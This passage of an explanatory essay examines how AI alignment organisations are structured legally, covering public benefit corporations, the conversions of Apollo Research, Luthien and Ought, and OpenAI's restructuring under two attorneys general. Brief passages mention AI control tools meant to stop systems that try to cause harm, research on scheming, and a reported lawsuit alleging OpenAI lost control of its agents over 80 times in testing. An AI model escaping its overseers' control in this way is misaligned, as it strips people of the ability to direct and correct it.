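The choice of structure could matter a great deal when an alignment company is sold. Suppose one AI developer offers $300 million for the invented lab and plans to end its public research, while another offers $250 million and promises to continue it. An ordinary board that had decided to sell would find it hard to defend the lower bid. A PBC's board could recommend it, though investors would receive about $17 million less and the founders and staff $33 million less. The shareholders would still have to approve the sale, so the lower bid could succeed only if enough of them were willing to accept less money. The second buyer might also break its promise unless the lab put it in the sale contract.

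Narrow enforcement also has an advantage. If everyone affected by a company could sue its directors, a safety lab might face claims from an AI developer whose product it had criticised, or from people who thought it published too much or too little. Directors might then choose whatever was easiest to defend in court. A founder with unpopular ideas about alignment needs some protection from such lawsuits.

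On balance, the critics are right that PBC status lets outsiders demand little, and the defenders are right that it helps directors who already want to put safety first, because it makes it harder for investors to punish them for doing so. It does very little when directors don't want to. A donor or researcher choosing between alignment companies would learn more from who can dismiss the directors, whether the mission seats are occupied, and what the company has promised in contracts that someone else can enforce.

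Legal power may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure from thousands of employees who own its shares, and since the listing, a falling share price during a dispute would add to that pressure.

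## How charities become companies, and companies under a charity

Apollo Research and Luthien both began as nonprofits and later became companies. Other alignment groups may do the same, because a nonprofit that develops something customers want cannot sell shares to pay for its growth. OpenAI instead kept its charity and in 2019 created a company under the charity's control.

### Why founders cannot take the assets with them

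Because a charity's assets must stay in charitable use, its founders cannot take its code, data, name or money with them when they form a company.

Suppose the invented lab had started as a charity and its software was worth $2 million. If the founders had the charity sell the software to their own company for $500,000, they would gain $1.5 million at the charity's expense. They would have to repay the $1.5 million and pay a $375,000 penalty tax on insiders. They would owe another $3 million if they did not repay in time, and the charity could lose its tax exemption.

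When a charity's work moves to a new company, its researchers can usually resign and join that company, and nobody has to pay the charity for them. This matters a great deal in alignment research because anyone can already use published papers and open-source code, and much of the remaining knowledge is in the researchers' heads. The lawful price for an alignment charity's assets may therefore be quite low, even if donors spent years paying for the team to learn its work.

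### The steps of a lawful conversion

A charity that "converts" usually stays a charity. It sells some of its assets to a separate company, and most of its staff move there. The order varies, but the main steps are these:

1. The founders set up the new company, often as a Delaware PBC.
2. Directors who will have no shares or job in the company take charge of the charity's side of the deal. If every director is a founder, the charity has to recruit new ones first.
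3. An outside valuer estimates what the assets are worth.
4. The company buys the assets at that price, in cash, shares or both.
5. The charity settles its grants with the people who gave them.
6. The charity decides how to use the sale price and any money it has left.

Valuation is difficult because few people have bought alignment software. A valuer can estimate the cost of rebuilding it, look for sales of similar software or forecast what it will earn, and the three methods may give very different answers. If investors value the new company at $20 million a few weeks after it paid the charity $2 million for the software, the charity's directors will have to explain the difference. They can prepare by asking to see any investors' offers before they agree a price.

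When a charity sells to insiders, the steps that protect its salary decisions, such as advance approval by independent directors, also protect the sale price.

Cash gives the charity a fixed sum to spend on its mission, while shares let it benefit if the company succeeds. Suppose the charity takes its $2 million as 800,000 of the founders' 8 million shares, at the investors' price of $2.50. If the company later sells for $300 million, the charity gets $20 million. If it sells for $12 million, the investors take their $10 million first and the charity gets only $200,000. If the company fails, the charity gets nothing.

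If a donor made a grant for a particular project, the charity has to finish the project, return the money or get the donor's agreement to a new use. An unrestricted gift belongs to the charity, but the charity still cannot give it to the founders' company. The charity could, however, pay the company a fair price to complete a research project if the independent directors approved.

### What attorneys general can do

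Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes. California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets, including those of nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so a Delaware charity with an office in San Francisco answers to both attorneys general.

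A charity incorporated in California must generally give the state's attorney general 20 days' notice before it sells nearly all its assets. The attorney general can then ask for better terms or go to court. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit business in the 1990s, state regulators made it endow two charitable foundations with about $3 billion.

No alignment group of ordinary size has assets on that scale, and an attorney general's staff may do no more than read the notice. In that case, the independent directors are the charity's main protection.

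### Apollo Research

Apollo Research launched in 2023 with a team of eight, as a project of the research charity Rethink Priorities, and planned to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months. It said it might become a public benefit corporation, depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that made money and increased safety. The products it suggested were paid audits, attempts to break customers' models, and interpretability tools.

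The founders would have preferred donors or governments to pay for everything, and were unsure whether a for-profit could fully serve the goal of reducing catastrophic risks from AI. If they did form a company, they intended to make sure they had no legal duty to maximise profit.

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation (PBC) more than two and a half years later, in January 2026. It gave three reasons. Demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also thought safety research had to become much larger to match the risks, and expected this to be easier as a PBC. Finally, it believed the safety of advanced AI would become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

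These reasons are most convincing for Apollo's products. Apollo has formed a separate team to build safety tools, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents, and donors have little reason to subsidise software that businesses would buy. The reasons are weaker for testing the models of a few leading developers, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments from donors for similar work later that year. But Apollo could not have known this in January, and the two groups might have competed for the same donors.

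The venture firm Fifty Years (50Y) led Apollo's seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors. Apollo did not announce how much it raised. It expects philanthropists to keep paying for part of its work. If they do, some of its researchers will depend less on product sales than Conjecture's did.

Apollo, the buyer, hired the firm that valued its intellectual property. This is weaker evidence of a fair price than a valuation commissioned by the seller, because a buyer benefits from a low figure. The nonprofit's directors may have checked the valuation themselves, but Apollo did not say in its announcement who approved the sale for the nonprofit, what the company bought or how much it paid.

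Apollo had also not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, though it suggested that some of the remaining money might go to the science of scheming or to policies to prevent people from losing control of AI.

### What Apollo's donors lost and gained

Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $3.7 million to Apollo while it was a nonprofit project. Others can use the research those grants paid for where Apollo published it, and the nonprofit received the sale price. Apollo had also told foundations in advance that it might become a PBC. But the donors received no shares, and the company's owners will keep any profit from what it builds next.

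A hypothetical example shows why this could bother a donor. Donors give a charity $4 million over two years. The founders then form a company, which buys the charity's software for $2 million, and investors value the company at $20 million before investing. The charity has $2 million to spend, while the founders and staff own shares worth $20 million on paper.

Much of the difference reflects what investors expect from the team's future work, which the charity never owned. But donors funded the riskiest years, when nobody knew whether the team could do the work. Investors would probably have paid less for shares in a group without the record built in those years.

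A donor who cares only about safety may still be satisfied if the company does more useful research than the charity could have. She is worse off if it shifts towards products, because a threat to stop her grants has less effect on a company with other funding. She could protect herself by asking, when she makes the grant, for a written promise that the charity will receive shares if the project becomes a company.

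### Luthien

Luthien builds open-source tools for AI control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. *Luthien*, an undated listing by the University of Washington's innovation office, CoMotion, describes it as a nonprofit. In early 2026 Luthien explained its move to public benefit corporation (PBC) status in a post on what appears to be a test version of its website, so some details may not be final.

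Luthien had joined the second round of startups at Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator (a short programme that offers startups advice and often money). That round ran from January to April and accepted only for-profits. Luthien also said that grantmakers moved too slowly for a market in which companies were rapidly adopting coding agents, and that it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax status.

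These reasons concern speed more than the research itself. A quick grant could have met part of the need, but it couldn't have met the accelerator's condition. Slow grants are a much bigger problem for a group selling software in a fast-moving market than for one whose research will take several years.

Luthien said it had no intellectual property to transfer, because the founders had assigned their work directly to the PBC when they incorporated it. That is a simple solution if the nonprofit never acquired any rights. If the founders had written some of the software as employees of the nonprofit, it could have had a claim to that software, though open-source code would probably not have been worth much.

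The company contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and handled the grants case by case. It did not say whether anyone got money back. Luthien's change was probably much cheaper than Apollo's because it came before the nonprofit had much to sell. Founders who expect to need investors save money by deciding early, but they have less time to test whether donors would support them.

### Ought and Elicit

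Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to use machine learning to help people reason well. It built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and that most of its staff had moved there (Ought, 2023).

Ought's account of who approved the sale is clearer than Apollo's. Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company, made the decision using an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. Ought kept a stake in Elicit, and the board thought its value made the sale a good financial decision for the nonprofit.

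Elicit raised $9 million in a seed round led by Fifty Years, which later led Apollo's. More than 200,000 researchers were using the product each month, so it was already popular when the nonprofit sold it. That makes the nonprofit's stake more important, because a fixed cash price could easily have been too low.

Donors were still supporting Ought shortly before the sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), published that July, records a recommended grant of $358,000 for general support. The institute described Ought as a product-driven lab building Elicit, so it knew its money might help a product. If Elicit does well, some of the gain will return to a charity, which can spend it on research without customers. Ought expected to do very little for several years and to resume its activities only if Elicit paid profits to its investors.

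| | Ought, 2023 | Apollo Research, 2026 | Luthien, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | To raise money and expand Elicit | Growing demand and a future market | An accelerator's rules and slow grants |
| Who decided for the nonprofit | Three independent directors | Not announced | Not announced |
| Outside valuation | Yes | Yes, hired by Apollo | None, as it reported nothing to transfer |
| What the nonprofit received | A stake in Elicit | The assessed value of its intellectual property | Nothing for intellectual property |
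| Nonprofit's future | Minimal activity | Undecided | Not announced |

Of the three, Ought is the best model for a charity with a promising product, because independent directors approved the sale and the charity can profit if the company succeeds. But a stake in one young company cannot pay for research in the meantime.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money than donors were giving. The subsidiary limited how much investors could make. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

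OpenAI's nonprofit board ran the whole group and did not have to put investors first. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that investors had to sign an agreement saying it "would be wise" to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still invested $10 billion in 2023, so strong nonprofit control did not drive large investors away.

Investors became more demanding as the sums grew. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI and made part of it conditional on a restructuring.

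Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion. But the nonprofit would have lost control of the business, so nobody outside the company could have enforced the mission through the nonprofit.

### What the attorneys general changed

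Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, after news of OpenAI's restructuring plan emerged. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to check whether the nonprofit was getting fair treatment. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The two offices then negotiated conditions for several months before agreeing in October not to object.

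Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared the old structure, the December plan and the outcome:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None, beyond a shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can stop unsafe releases |
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | At best, a balance | Mission only on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
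| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the limits | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| General AI, once developed | Nonprofit would govern it | No special right | No special right |

OpenAI's investors got ordinary shares with no limit on their profits. Its nonprofit got a much larger stake but lost its claim to profits above the old limits. OpenAI has not published all the details of those limits, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exchange was fair.

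According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new company at the time, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would make the foundation favour speed when the public might need caution.

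### The foundation's powers on paper

The foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company cannot change its mission, sell itself or, in most cases, create other shares with votes on directors without the foundation's written approval.

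Ordinary investors can therefore buy as much of the company as they like without gaining the right to appoint directors. Shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the foundation may not dismiss more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

When the foundation owned 26 per cent of the shares, it could not block the removal of a director on its own. The other shareholders could remove one if about 90 per cent of their shares voted to do so. If new funding rounds cut the foundation's stake to 20 per cent, 83 per cent would be enough. The foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director for putting the mission first but could not install one of their own.

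The agreement with California also gives the attorney general a continuing role. The foundation's board members must be available to meet with his office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

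But the agreement lets the foundation's board give up the foundation's Class N shares, and most of that board also runs the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, counted 11 foundation directors, all of whom except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sat on the company's board. Christiano, one of the directors who had approved Ought's sale of Elicit, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline for naming a second separate director.

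The directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their different duties. This training can remind them which duty applies, but it does not make it easier for them to dismiss themselves or a colleague for neglecting the mission.

### The foundation's control in practice

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This was too strong, since the board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, and Kolter later testified that his safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Altman's quick return does support Weissman's broader point.

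Briefly delaying a release is a fairly mild test. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the foundation had not appointed a chief executive. Part-time directors without staff depend on the company to tell them about problems.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee. The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened. The foundation's control should have been strongest here, because the company's directors must consider only the mission on matters of safety and security.

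California sued the foundation and the company in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

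The court has not ruled on these claims. Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which also apply to ordinary companies. If he wins, a judge could order changes that the foundation did not make itself. Any penalty the foundation paid would come out of charitable money.

A stock-market listing would bring in many new shareholders who never agreed to treat their money as a donation. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, but Altman later said it would not happen that year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*. He called the timing ill-advised because of safety concerns and said OpenAI felt no pressure to list. The Class N shares could survive a listing, as Anthropic's special shares did, but Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will.

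So far, the foundation has kept formal control of the company mainly because two attorneys general insisted on it, after the foundation's own board had proposed giving it up. A small alignment charity that owned a company would probably not get the same attention. The charity would need directors who did not also run the company, and enough money of its own to pay people to monitor the company.

### When a donor goes to court

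Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money while it was a nonprofit, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft to undo the change. He asked the court to remove Altman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the foundation up to $150 billion.

A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 after two hours, and the judge agreed. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury and judge found he had sued too late, because he had known about the actions he complained of for more than three years. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

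OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy had argued more broadly to the jury that Musk's money came without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict did not settle that point, but the argument is a warning to anyone who makes an unrestricted gift. A donor who wants a say in a later conversion should write that right into the grant agreement and see a lawyer soon after the charity announces a plan she dislikes.

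### From a company to a nonprofit

Examples of an alignment company becoming a charity are hard to find. The owners would have to give up their shares or accept that the company's assets will never make them money. A startup with no profits would not save tax by donating its software. Conjecture closed, and Connor Leahy moved to an existing nonprofit.

However, large technology companies have given away individual projects. Meta handed PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks, to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025 with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Both projects are more useful when competitors adopt them, and competitors are more willing to rely on something that a rival does not own.

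The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit trade association, not a charity, and technology companies pay to be members. It can protect a project from control by one company but not from the industry's shared interests. An AI developer that wanted its rivals to adopt its test for deceptive behaviour could give the test to such an association. If it also wanted the public to trust the results, it would do better to choose a nonprofit that AI developers do not fund or govern.
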